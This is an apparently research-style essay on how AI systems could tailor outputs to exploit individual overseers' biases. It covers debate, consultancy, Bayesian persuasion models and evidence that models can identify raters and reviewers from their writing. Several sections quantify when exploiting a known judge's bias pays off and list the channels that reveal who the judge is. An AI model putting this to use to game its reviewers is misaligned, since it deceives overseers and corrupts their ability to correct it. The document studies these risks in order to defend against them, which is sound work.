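# Protecting human overseers of AI from outputs tailored to their individual biases

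## How people judge AI outputs, and how their judgements go wrong

People judge AI outputs during training, when their verdicts shape what a system learns to do, and during use, when they decide whether to accept what it has produced. A person in either role is an *overseer*. Some of the mistakes overseers make are particular to the individual. For example, one reviewer might trust anything with a citation in it, while another might distrust every short answer. A system with information about who will review its work could exploit that person's bias instead of doing the work well. *Tailoring* means choosing an output based on known or inferred traits of the person who will judge it. Protecting overseers against tailoring is a new problem in AI safety, and some of the candidate protections come from forensic science, where experts also have to judge evidence without being swayed by irrelevant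 information.

### Judging in training and judging finished work

Human judgement usually enters an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Raters read pairs of responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers typically pool all their raters' comparisons before fitting the reward model, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, so a single score represents everyone's judgement. The reward model can score millions of outputs that no person will read, but it also learns to over-reward whatever the raters regularly over-reward.

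Developers also use AI models as raters, though Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) warn in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that machine labels can be brittle. Even then, a person still has to decide at some stage what counts as good work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

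People also review finished work from AI. A programmer reads a change that an AI agent proposes and merges it or sends it back. A scientist reads an AI-written analysis and decides whether to believe it. These reviews are less reliable when the reviewer cannot easily check the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI does safety research, human approval of hard-to-check work does not indicate that it is correct, so systematic errors can go unnoticed.

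Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions of the kind that oversight involves, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Committees of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model, working alone, was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers had picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so neither figure is a general measure of ability. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the committees were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when raters saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. The researchers could not establish that raters had been assigned to the two conditions at random, so the difference may not be due to the help alone. Still, the result is consistent with an old worry that people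 follow machine advice most readily when they ought to be correcting it.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell, just from reading it, whether or how the code will run. Their approval is then a poor reward. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people correctly judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided, usually by reducing a hard question to easier ones that people can judge reliably. One such method, which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call rater assistance, gives the rater an AI assistant that points out flaws in the output.

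Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday destination. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now decide. The method relies on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

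In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for one answer, and the judge can question the system. Experimenters use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy also occurs in ordinary use, when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

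The evidence so far favours debate over consultancy for human judges, with some reservations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy barely changed accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but made the judges more confident. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker form of debate, in which participants saw a model's arguments for both answers before questioning it freely. This gave no overall advantage, though accuracy improved in the cases where the model was wrong.

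In their experiment, Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed beforehand but did not tell the debaters. Their result is therefore about debaters who could not tailor their arguments to those beliefs.

### Bias and noise

Suppose three teachers mark the same essay, and a perfect marker would give it 60 out of 100. The essay is long and fluent, which leads each teacher to add 5 marks it does not deserve. Anna hates bad spelling and takes off 6. Ben loves the essay's several historical anecdotes and adds 8. Carla finds them a little tiresome and takes off 2. Each mark also varies randomly by a point or two, and would vary differently if the teacher read the essay again next week.

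| Teacher | True quality | Shared bias | Individual bias | Noise | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | +5 | −6 | +1 | 60 |
| Ben | 60 | +5 | +8 | −2 | 71 |
| Carla | 60 | +5 | −2 | +2 | 65 |

An overseer's score for an AI output breaks down in the same way:

score = true quality + shared bias + individual bias + noise

*True quality* is the score that a judge without flaws would give. Nobody observes it directly, so Anna's mark looks no more trustworthy than the other two, even though it happens to be exactly right. *Shared bias* is error that most overseers make in the same direction. *Individual bias* is systematic error that one overseer makes and the others do not. Individual biases average to zero over the whole pool, because anything the overseers have in common counts as shared bias. *Noise* is variation without any pattern.

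It helps to separate these errors because they need different remedies. If Ben marks the essay many times, his average settles at 73, which is free of noise but still includes his fondness for anecdotes. (Averaging *n* independent readings divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of *n*, so four readings halve it.) Averaging across the three teachers as well removes their individual biases and leaves 65. The remaining 5 marks of error come from a shared weakness for long and fluent prose, so adding more teachers with the same weakness won't remove them.

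But that calculation assumes the pupil wrote the essay without knowing who would mark it. Biases are reactions to something in the work, so an essay without anecdotes would have earned nothing extra from Ben. A pupil who knows that Ben is the marker can add more anecdotes, and the bias that cancels out over the pool then works entirely in the pupil's favour.

Among the biases that raters share, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the impression that longer answers are more helpful and a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. Recchia and colleagues add *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Evidence of individual bias comes from the courts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that a few simple conditions reproduced most of each judge's decisions, leaving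 between 2% and 33% of a judge's cases unexplained. However, a model that predicted one judge well did much worse on another, and two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Court judges are not AI raters, but their habits were steady enough for a simple model to learn from past decisions, and tailoring outputs to a rater would depend on the same kind of regularity.

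The terms are harder to separate than the sum suggests. A rater's condition can change during a day's work, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether such changes systematically distort preference labels. If fatigue makes one rater reliably harsher every afternoon, that is individual bias, although it may look like noise to anyone who doesn't account for the time of day. Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken, as when one wants a detailed answer and another a short one. The four-part score makes sense only when raters can be right or wrong about some quality of the output, such as whether code runs or a plan is safe.

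A low overall error rate can be misleading. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge in a debate as a source of answers to small questions, some of which are wrong. The protocol can overcome random errors by asking often enough, but it has to avoid systematic errors by finding different questions. Suppose the judge errs on only 1% of the questions that people ordinarily meet. Trained debaters may steer the argument towards unusual questions, most of which the judge gets wrong. The judge's accuracy on everyday questions would then be a poor guide to how the debate will end.

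### A problem for social scientists

Irving and Askell were early in treating this as a research problem about people. In 2019 they called on social scientists to join AI safety, arguing that only experiments on humans can settle uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias. They proposed running debates with people in all the roles, without waiting for AI systems that could argue well. They also expected judges to differ, and asked whether one could find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently outperform professionals. They noted that the choice of judge affects the debaters, because once the judge is fixed, training produces debaters that either help that judge or exploit the judge's weaknesses.

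In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, with one of them lying. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. Knowledge about the judge is useful to an honest debater too, so a protection that withholds it may leave such misunderstandings uncorrected.

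The fullest recent statement of the problem comes from The Alignment Project, a UK AISI-led fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control. Under the heading of systematic human error, it asks how to train a model on flawed human judgements so that its outputs are in fact good. It assumes that the quality of the outputs is knowable in principle, and that the model has more expertise than the raters and any AI assistants advising them. The statement lists several ways raters can put systematic error into the training signal, starting with "idiosyncratic priors", which are beliefs a particular rater held before seeing the output. The others include limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. In the four-part score, idiosyncratic priors are a source of individual bias.

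The Alignment Project calls this a mechanism design problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that sets rules, such as those of an auction or election, so that participants pursuing their own ends still produce a good result. This framing shifts attention from improving the raters to designing the procedure around them. The project suggests weighting each judgement by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters' judgements, and letting raters talk before they vote. What participants know about each other is normally central to such a design, but none of the eight example questions under systematic human error addresses what the model knows about the rater.

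### The forensic comparison

Fingerprint examiners have long faced a related problem. They compare a print from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a suspect's print and decide whether the same finger left both. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, describes this task as telling signal from background. Prints from the same finger generally look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the two ranges overlap, so examiners need a threshold of similarity above which they declare a match. Lowering the threshold produces more false identifications, raising it produces more false exclusions, and no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

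Anything that moves the threshold will change the verdict even though the prints stay the same. Police work can expose examiners to information that might move it, such as a suspect's criminal record or confession. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements after receiving this sort of information. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* distinguishes cognitive bias, an unintentional error to which competent and dedicated professionals are prone, from prejudice in the everyday sense. The field had to address such bias because a biased expert can help to convict an innocent person, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* notes.

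Three protections were developed or adopted in response to this concern: hiding irrelevant information from the examiner, choosing the examiner at random, and having a second examiner judge the evidence without knowing the first one's conclusion. All three suit evidence that stays the same whoever examines it. A burglar doesn't know which examiner will compare his fingerprints, and couldn't change them if he did. An AI system, however, produces the output that its overseer will judge, and it may have some idea of who that overseer is. Can such systems recognise and exploit the weaknesses of particular overseers, and if so, how much would protections built against honest error do to stop them?

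## What a system gains by knowing who will judge it

### A stricter definition of tailoring

A system tailors an output when it chooses that output because of what it knows or guesses about the overseer's individual bias. Defining tailoring as "adapting to the judge" would be too broad, because it would cover both a pupil who adds anecdotes to please Ben, his judge, and a doctor who explains a diagnosis to a child in simple terms, and nobody needs protection from the doctor's explanation.

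In most cases, we can tell whether a system tailored its output to an overseer's bias by asking what it would do if it knew its overseer had the same knowledge and needs but lacked the bias. If it would choose a different output, it tailored the original. The pupil would drop the anecdotes for a marker who was as well read as Ben but didn't care for them, but the doctor would use the same simple words for any child of that age.

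A system can tailor its outputs to a judge without intent or anything resembling a plan. For example, training might lead it to write longer answers for a rater who overvalues length. No one can detect tailoring from a single output, because a system that knew nothing about the judge might have written the same text. An experimenter has to change what the system knows about its judge, keep the task the same, and compare the outputs.

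### Sycophancy, shared bias and ordinary helpfulness

The behaviour most similar to tailoring is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users too readily. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions. The user must express or imply a belief, preference or view of themselves; the response must shift towards it; and the shift must make the response less sound, for instance by omitting a correction the user needed. A friendly tone or an adapted style alone does not meet the second condition. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, likewise count only inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault.

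A system can tailor its output to an overseer without agreeing with any view the overseer holds. Suppose a reviewer trusts anything with citations in it, and a system pads its report with irrelevant ones for that reason. This is tailoring, but it isn't sycophancy by Li and colleagues' rule, because the reviewer has expressed no opinion about the report's subject and the padding is a matter of style. A system that praises every user's poetry is sycophantic but isn't tailoring, because its praise doesn't depend on who the user is. A system does both when it endorses a mistaken belief because this particular overseer holds it.

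Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models requests written for invented users, and placed different material before each request. A profile of the matching user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. At least some of the effect of personal material was therefore not due to tailoring to the user.

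A system can exploit a shared bias using only general knowledge of people. If it writes fluent, confident nonsense because most readers reward fluency, it would do so for any of them, and replacing one overseer with another would not change its output.

Ordinary helpfulness, though, often does depend on the individual. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of personal advice, where a model should consider how users see themselves and still offer constructive guidance. In a political discussion, it can recognise the user's views and also introduce others. Adapting in these ways improves the true quality of the output, because an explanation is worse if its reader cannot follow it. A beginner needs a simple explanation even if they have no biases.

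### Two hard cases

Suppose a reviewer trained as a statistician has to decide whether an AI agent's plan is safe. The agent gives her only true information and several sound arguments for the plan, with the statistical one first. She follows that argument better than the others, but she also gives statistical arguments more weight than they deserve.

Whether this is tailoring depends on whether the agent chose the order because she is a statistician or because she weighs the arguments incorrectly. If it would use the same order for a statistician who weighed them correctly, it is explaining the plan in terms she understands. If it would start with something else for that statistician, it is using her bias.

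Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers another test. It treats sharing evidence as a legitimate way to change someone's mind and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. As a rough guide, it is a red flag if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset on finding out. If the agent began with statistics because the reviewer knows the subject, it could easily tell her so, but it would be harder to tell her that it did so because she overrates statistics and would be less critical of what followed. The two tests agree here, but both depend on the agent's reason for the choice, which the reviewer cannot see.

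In the second case, a reviewer distrusts short answers. A system has found a correct four-line proof but predicts that she would reject it, so it pads the proof to a full page. This is tailoring, because the system would have given an unbiased reviewer the four lines. But the padding leads her to correctly accept a proof she would otherwise have rejected.

Anthropic's two standards conflict in this case. The reviewer might not mind learning that the system wrote a long proof because she tends to reject short ones. But the rule against exploiting biases has no exception for true conclusions. It seems best to keep the padded proof within the definition, because the same padding could get a false proof past her. Hiding her identity from the system would prevent it from tailoring either kind of proof to her, but she would go on rejecting short proofs that are correct.

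### The value of knowing the judge

Suppose a system wants the highest score it can get, and that any overseer in a pool is equally likely to judge its output. If it knows who the judge is, it can choose whichever output that person scores highest. If it knows only the pool, it has to settle on one output for everybody, and does best with the one that has the highest average score. The gain from knowing the judge is the difference:

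gain = (average over overseers of each one's highest score) − (highest average score of any single output)

In symbols, with *s*ᵢ(*x*) for the score that overseer *i* gives to output *x*, and *n* overseers:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₓ sᵢ(x) − maxₓ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(x)

A system that knows which overseer will judge it can submit the output that overseer rates highest, instead of one compromise for all overseers. Decision theorists call the average gain in score the expected value of perfect information. The gain is never negative, because the system can still submit the compromise. It is zero when all overseers rate the same output highest.

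The argument assumes that overseers score in the same way whether or not the system knows who they are. If they knew that it did, they might become more suspicious and mark it down, and then the knowledge could cost the system something. The formula also counts every kind of gain, including the gain from explaining things at the reader's level. It measures tailoring only where the differences between the overseers' scores come from their biases, as they do in this invented example:

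| Output | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flawed A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Flawed B | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Flawed C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

If these overseers share no bias, their individual biases cancel out and the average scores equal the true quality, which is 6 for the honest output and 5 for each flawed one. A system that knows its judge scores 9 by submitting the flawed output that matches that judge's bias, while a system that doesn't know does best with the honest output and scores 6. Knowing the judge therefore gains the system 3 points, and the overseer receives an output worth 5 instead of 6.

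A real system may only be able to guess who the judge is. Let *a* be the probability that it guesses correctly. Tailoring then earns 9 with probability *a* and 3 otherwise, an average of 9*a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 + 6*a*. This is more than the honest output's 6 when *a* exceeds one half. A blind guess among three people is right a third of the time and earns 5 on average, so a system with no information about the judge does better by being honest.

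A system that identifies its overseers less than half the time can still gain by tailoring outputs to them, so the number to worry about is how often it is both confident and right. Suppose it recognises the judge with certainty in 20% of cases and has no idea in the rest. If it guessed blindly in the other 80%, it would be right about 47% of the time overall, and tailoring every output would earn about 5.8. But if it tailored only when certain and submitted honest work otherwise, it would earn 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6, more than the 6 it would earn from honest work alone.

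The threshold also depends on the score a system gets after a wrong guess. If overseers gave the mismatched outputs 5 instead of 3, tailoring would be worthwhile once *a* exceeded a quarter, and even a blind guess is right more often than that. Anonymity protects the overseers in the table because they disagree so strongly, with each disliking the flaws that another rewards.

### A flaw that every overseer rewards

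If there is also a fourth flawed output that scores 8 with all three overseers, anonymity no longer protects the honest output. The fourth output's true quality is also 5, and the other 3 points come from a shared bias, such as a weakness for fluent prose. A system that doesn't know its judge will submit this output and score 8, while one that does will still tailor its output and score 9. Anonymity then determines only which flawed output the overseer receives, because the honest output scores lower than both.

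The gain from knowing the judge has fallen from 3 points to 1, and tailoring helps the system only if it can identify the judge with a probability above five sixths. A small gain can therefore mean that tailoring adds little risk because overseers are easy to fool without it.

How widely a bias is shared depends on who is judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for validating answers in three large collections of human judgements, checking whether the preferred answer in each pair was more or less agreeable towards the user than the other. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which has judgements from annotators in five countries, the margin was only 1.5 points.

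The pools differed more when the user was wrong. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Endorsing such claims could therefore be expected to help a system with Chatbot Arena's voters, even without information about the individual voter, and to hurt it slightly with Community Alignment's.

Individual annotators can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. Across Community Alignment, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 15.8% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 14.3%. If each annotator consistently favored one kind of answer, their biases would cancel out in the average, but a system that could tell the annotators apart could still use those biases. We can't tell from the published averages whether annotators were consistent in this way.

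### A judge who makes no mistakes

So far the system has benefited from overseers' errors, but it can also benefit from knowing a judge who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts whenever she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the result in full.

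If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the remaining 40. The judge knows that exactly half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so she convicts them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

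The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. His only constraint is that her beliefs must be right on average. She is 50% certain of guilt 60% of the time and certain of innocence the other 40%, which averages to the 30% chance of guilt she started with. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, her certainty would fall below 50% and she would stop convicting. The prosecutor has to know her threshold to get this close to it.

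The investigation doesn't help the judge, who is right in 70 cases out of 100 with it and would have been right in just as many if she had acquitted everyone. An AI agent would be in a similar position to the prosecutor if it chose which tests to run on its own code and truthfully reported all the results to a reviewer whose standard for approval it knew.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor gains at least as much in this model as he would under any other form of communication with the same rational judge. That includes saying whatever he likes, since she would discount what he said. This limit doesn't hold for judges who can be fooled, so an AI system facing human overseers might gain more than the model allows.

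### Two judges with different standards

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that if the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's preferences, their model can be extended by averaging the prosecutor's payoff over the judges he might face. They give no figures for this case, so the figures for two judges below are an original calculation using their method.

Suppose a lenient judge convicts at 50% certainty and a strict judge at 75%, and each is equally likely to hear a case. Neither makes an error of reasoning, but if there is one correct standard of proof, at least one of them departs from it, and that departure is an individual bias.

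A prosecutor who knows he is facing the lenient judge uses the investigation described above and gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, 30 of them wrongful. For the strict judge, he needs a more accurate investigation, in which three quarters of the people incriminated are guilty. This one incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones, so he gets 40 convictions. Across the two judges, he averages 50 convictions per 100 defendants, 20 of them wrongful.

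If he doesn't know which judge he will face, he has to choose one investigation for both. The less accurate one gets 60 convictions from the lenient judge and none from the strict one, an average of 30. The more accurate one gets 40 from each. No mixture of the two does better, so he chooses the accurate one, and wrongful convictions fall from 20 to 10.

The result changes if 80% of the judges are lenient. The less accurate investigation now averages 0.8 × 60 = 48 convictions, more than 40, so he designs his investigation for the lenient judge and gives up on persuading the strict one.

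| Per 100 defendants | Convictions | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the judges lenient, prosecutor knows the judge | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Half the judges lenient, judge hidden | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% of judges lenient, prosecutor knows the judge | 56 | 26 | 0 |
| 80% of judges lenient, judge hidden | 48 | 24 | 6 |

Hiding the judge's identity from the prosecutor now lowers wrongful convictions only from 26 to 24. It also leads the strict judge to acquit everyone, because the evidence never meets her standard. This adds 6 wrongful acquittals, so total errors rise from 26 to 30.

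Hiding the judge's identity protects defendants much less once more than two thirds of the judges are lenient. It prevents about 13 wrongful convictions per 100 defendants just below that share, but only about 3 just above it. By the gain formula, knowing the judge gives the prosecutor 10 more convictions per 100 defendants when half the judges are lenient and 8 more when 80% are. These gains are nearly equal, although anonymity protects defendants well in the first pool and badly in the second. Assessing what anonymity would achieve therefore requires measuring the overseers' errors as well as the system's score.

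The lenient judge benefits most from a well-mixed pool. She is right in 70 cases out of 100 when the prosecutor knows she will be the judge, and in 90 when he has to allow for the chance that it will be her strict colleague, even though she is no stricter herself.

### When the sender can only guess or ask

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the basic model assumes the sender knows the receiver's preferences exactly, which may not be true in most applications. Economists have since studied senders who know less. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021), the sender doesn't know how common each type of receiver is and plans for the worst case. The paper notes that facing one receiver of unknown type is equivalent to publicly addressing a population of different receivers. An anonymous overseer is in the same position as a member of that audience.

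With the two judges, a prosecutor who planned for the worst would always choose the more accurate investigation, because it guarantees him 40 convictions whatever the mix of judges, while the other could leave him with none. Hiding the composition of the pool as well as the individual judge would then cut wrongful convictions to 10, even when 80% of judges are lenient. This would probably not work during training, because an AI system would learn from its rewards which outputs do well with the pool.

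A sender who doesn't know the receiver's type can also ask. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) compare a sender who gives everyone the same information with one who first asks receivers about their type and adjusts the information to the answer, which may be untruthful. They prove that asking gains the sender nothing when the receiver has only two choices, such as convicting or acquitting, and both sides' payoffs depend linearly on the unknown fact.

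Suppose the prosecutor asks each of the two judges which standard she applies and promises an investigation to match. The lenient judge does better by claiming to be strict, because she then decides 90 cases out of 100 correctly instead of 70. Both judges therefore say they are strict, so the prosecutor can't tell them apart and is back to 40 convictions.

The result doesn't extend to receivers with three or more actions. Kolotilin and colleagues show in a supplement that a sender who asks can then generally achieve outcomes that no single investigation could. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) studies a more general setting, in which the sender offers a menu of ways to disclose information, designed so that each receiver does best by answering truthfully. Asking can raise the sender's payoff there too. An AI system may therefore gain less by asking about a reviewer's standards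 when she can only approve or reject its work than when she scores it on a five-point scale.

All these receivers think about how the sender will use their answer before they give it. A rater who mentions her profession while asking a chatbot a question probably hasn't done so. The lenient judge can protect himself by claiming to be strict, but the rater can't use that defence if she doesn't realise she is revealing something about how she will judge.

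## Whether a system can tell who is judging it

A rater can unknowingly reveal her identity as well as her profession, through the name on her account or her writing style. The best models can now often identify who wrote a single unsigned text. It is less clear how much knowing a rater's name helps a system exploit her mistakes.

### How information about an overseer gets in

Information about an overseer can reach a system through at least five channels:

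| Channel | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | Name, employer | The e-mail address of a logged-in user |
| Stored memory | Facts and preferences from earlier sessions | A note that the user dislikes long answers |
| Earlier conversation | Profession, opinions, writing style | A question that only a statistician would ask |
| Written feedback and instructions | Expertise, recurring complaints, writing style | Comments on the first draft of a report |
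| Past ratings | Strictness, and what the person tends to accept | The review history of a software project |

Account data can reach a model without any action by the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that in mid-2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, added the user's e-mail address to the text the model reads when the user logged in with an Anthropic account. OpenClaw, another agent program, asks for the user's name during set-up. An agent with access to a computer may also find the owner's name in folder names, personal files or the settings of Git, the program most programmers use to record changes to code.

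Memory and review histories let an agent accumulate information about a reviewer. A reviewer who sends work back with the comment "too clever, write it the boring way" reveals one of her preferences. An agent that can read a year of such comments has a record of what she accepts and rejects. That record also includes any wrong decisions she made, with nothing to mark them as mistakes.

A system has fewer ways to tell who is judging it during training. Developers usually pool their raters' comparisons, so the reward doesn't show who would have judged a particular answer. But requests can still identify a rater if the same person writes them and rates the answers, because they carry her style and interests. Even if neither model was given her name, the reward model could then learn that answers to requests in that style score better with citations, and the language model would learn to add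 them.

### Naming the author of one text

Kelsey Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument in April 2026, gave early public evidence of how much writing can reveal about its author. Piper, a journalist, pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 with the memory feature off, and the model named her as the most likely author. It did the same on a friend's computer and through the API, which developers use to send text directly to a model. The model also recognised her from a school progress report and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. However, prolific journalists are easier to identify than most people, and one reader objected that the training data might include her earlier tests of this kind.

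Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published the systematic evidence in November 2026, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples for comparison, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The prompt asked for a name even if the model was unsure, along with the clues it had used and its confidence in the answer.

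The study's largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. Co-author Hal Daumé III, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

Peer reviewers are overseers of a kind, since they read specialist work and say whether it is good. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, named the right reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews. The researchers also collected unpublished reviews from six volunteers, and four kinds of text that had appeared online only recently:

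| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Volunteers' unpublished reviews (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Published journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Research papers (120) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
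| Stories (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

For papers, any one of the co-authors counted as a correct answer, and for Reddit the model had to give the username.

Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of the 90 published reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers are often prominent. Its success rate across all the published reviews was much lower, partly because of AI writing. A detector labelled about half of all the published reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest.

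Some of the clues had little to do with style. Fable 5.2 named reviewers 80% of the time when they cited their own work and 17% of the time when they did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation, however. Subject matter also helps. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each topic and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. It did so for 53% of the papers when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when it read the full text and guessed the author. It makes no difference to an overseer whether style or subject matter identifies her, and a system that works on her requests already knows the subject.

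Length matters more in practice. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, while a rater who just clicks on the better of two answers writes nothing. Among the volunteers' reviews, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68% of the ordinary ones but only 31% of the much shorter summaries by senior reviewers, although those came from just two people. It identified who wrote 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

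A reviewer's comments come after her verdict, so a system can use them to tailor its next draft but not the work she has just judged. Oversight of an AI agent often consists of several such rounds of comments from the same person.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

Whether a system gains from tailoring its outputs depends, as in the example with three overseers, on how often it is both confident and right. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 17%. It stated at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, so it was both confident and right on roughly 22% of the texts.

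In that example, honest work scored 6. With Fable 5.2's record, a system that tailored every output would average only about 4.6, but one that tailored only when its stated confidence reached 25% would average about 6.6. Both figures assume that a system that correctly names the judge also infers the right bias from the name. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only about 5% of the time, so a system that relied on its confidence would score lower by tailoring than by doing honest work.

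The models were best at identifying people whose writing was probably common in their training data. Developers don't publish that data, so Desai and colleagues gave a model each person's name and asked it to rate the name's familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 didn't identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 69% of the comments from accounts with more than 500 posts in the same forum over a year, and 2% of those from accounts with none.

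This limit is weakening, though. Fable 5.2 named about twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. Longer reasoning also helps a model identify people it knows only slightly. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, and from zero to 8% on those it rated unfamiliar. It stayed at around 90% for the most familiar accounts.

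### Searching, and choosing from a short list

A model that doesn't recognise a writer can search the web to work out who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an AI agent web search and a summary of a person's posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the answers, and removed names and links from the summaries. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. In nearly all the others it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

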